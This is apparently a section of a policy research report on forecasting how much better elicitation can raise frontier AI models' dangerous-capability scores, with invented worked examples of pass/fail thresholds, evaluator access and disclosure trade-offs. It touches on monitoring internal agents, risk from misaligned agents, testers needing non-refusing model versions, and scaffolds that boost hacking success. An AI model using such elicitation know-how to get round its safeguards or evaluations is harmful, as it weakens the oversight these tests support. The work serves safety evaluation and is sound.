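A forecast of a benchmark score is useful for safety only if the score tracks what people could do with the model. Researchers usually check this with a human uplift study, which measures how much better people perform a task with a model than with ordinary tools such as internet search.

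To learn what elicitation adds, researchers would need three groups instead of the usual two: one with only the internet, one with the model in a basic setup, and one with the same model and the best available elicitation. Suppose better elicitation raised the model's score on biology questions from 42 to 58, but the second and third groups did equally well in the laboratory. The extra 16 points would have little bearing on the danger. If the third group did far better than the second, even a small gain on the benchmark would justify a wide safety margin.

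Such trials are slow, and ethics and law limit them to harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Outsiders also need to be able to scrutinize the methods. McCaslin and colleagues point out that without such scrutiny, Anthropic's trial of AI help with planning and acquiring biological weapons, described in its Claude 4 report, has limited value. Hacking is easier to study because an agent can attack a realistic network without human participants. In biology, researchers might manage only two or three trials, enough for a rough curve relating test scores to real performance.

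### A worked decision

Here is how these results could feed into one rule, with every number invented. A dangerous-capability test has a threshold of 60, and a model scores 42. The developer forecasts how far the score could rise before the next test, six months away. The model passes if

measured score + 95th percentile of the forecast gain < threshold.

If the 95th percentile is 16 points, the model passes at 58. If it is 20, the model fails at 62, and the developer must add safeguards or test again sooner.

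For a bell-shaped forecast, the 95th percentile is the average plus 1.645 times the standard deviation, which measures the forecast's width. The table compares three forecasts for the same model.

| Average gain | Standard deviation | 95th percentile | Score used for the decision | Result | Chance of reaching 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.9 | 16 | 58 | Pass | 2% |
| 8 | 7.3 | 20 | 62 | Fail | 9% |
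| 12 | 2.4 | 16 | 58 | Pass | under 1% |

The top two rows have the same average but opposite results. In the bottom row, the developer expects a 50% larger gain, yet the model passes because the forecast is narrow. A developer who reported only the average would rank the bottom row as the most dangerous, although it is the safest.

The research would narrow the forecast by reducing separate sources of error. Suppose the failing forecast has four, all independent, including error in the measured score. Their variances add up to 54, so the total standard deviation is about 7.3.

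| Source of error | Standard deviation | What would reduce it | Score used if this error is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few tasks in the test | 3 | More held-out tasks | 61.3 |
| Ability that the testers missed | 4 | Calibration on locked models | 60.7 |
| Interactions between methods | 2 | Controlled experiments | 61.7 |
| New methods before the next test | 5 | A record of scored forecasts | 59.8 |

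With these numbers, only halving the largest error changes the result from a fail to a pass. Common reporting has no row because it supplies the data for the others. Uplift studies affect the threshold itself. If the true danger point were uncertain, with a standard deviation of 6 around 60, the required margin would grow from 20 points to nearly 24, and a model would have to score about 36 or less to pass.

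Research could also widen a forecast's range. If scored forecasts turned out to be overconfident, evaluators would need a larger margin, and some models that now pass would fail.

The rule could also set the interval between tests, which Anthropic fixes at six months. Suppose the average gain of 8 comes entirely from new methods that arrive steadily. Testing after three months instead of six would halve that average and shrink the error from new methods, so the score used for the decision would fall from 62 to about 57. The model could then pass on the condition that the developer tested it again in three months.

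Real gains often don't follow a bell curve, though, because they come in jumps. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a new scaffold adds 30 points, and otherwise the gain is 5. The 95th-percentile gain is then 5, so the model passes with a projected score of 47, despite a 4% chance of reaching 72. If the chance of the jump were 6%, the 95th-percentile gain would be 30 and the model would fail. A sensible policy would therefore also account for the worst plausible jump and how much harm it could do.

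### Cost and access

Skilled people and repeated agent runs on the newest models will probably cost the most. In Gringras and Salahshoor's data, the most common main model in papers from early 2026 was still GPT-4o, released in 2024. They suggest that funders should pay for access to current models, though they did not test whether cost is the reason papers use older ones.

Outside testers need some kinds of access that money can't buy. METR, for example, had to run its 2024 experiment without full access to GPT-4's weights. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests, so testers also need a version of the model that will answer.

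More data or compute might make up for some missing access. Goyal and colleagues varied all three together and found that their relative importance depends on the audit. Data and compute mattered more than seeing inside the model when measuring unequal treatment of two groups, but access was decisive for detecting whether a company had swapped a model's real answers for others. They did not study elicitation, but their method would suit it. Researchers could give teams the same locked model with different levels of access, from a public interface to the full weights, and measure how many extra runs the teams with less access need to make up the difference.

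### What evaluators inside the laboratories could measure

Some of the evidence exists only inside the companies, which treat their post-training methods as trade secrets. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

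These evaluators could run the same tasks on a model before and after reinforcement learning to measure a gain that outsiders can only infer from pairs of released models. They could also compare the company's private scaffold with a public one. Old test records could show them how much an unchanged model's score rose as staff improved their methods, which would give forecasters the history they lack. Publishing the size of each gain, its date and the share of training compute used to produce it would reveal much less than publishing the methods behind it.

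Early examples were much narrower. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident but could not query the main model involved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but its subject was the risk from misaligned agents. Charnock and colleagues want the first regular assessments to cover monitoring, security controls and alignment, so someone would have to ask for elicitation gains to be measured as well.

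### The risk of publishing what works

Research on elicitation also improves elicitation, including for attackers. A paper showing that a certain scaffold doubles a model's success at hacking helps defenders work out how much margin they need, but it also shows attackers which scaffold to build. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed disclosures could leak scaffolding methods, and suggests redacting sensitive details that are not central to the results. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers omit such details from public reports if they shared them with an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and published a statement from that body.

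That compromise suits biology, where a precise recipe could be dangerous and few people need it. It is less useful for general methods such as longer runs and programming scaffolds, which companies already sell and describe. Keeping those methods secret would slow the researchers who measure the gains more than it would slow attackers.
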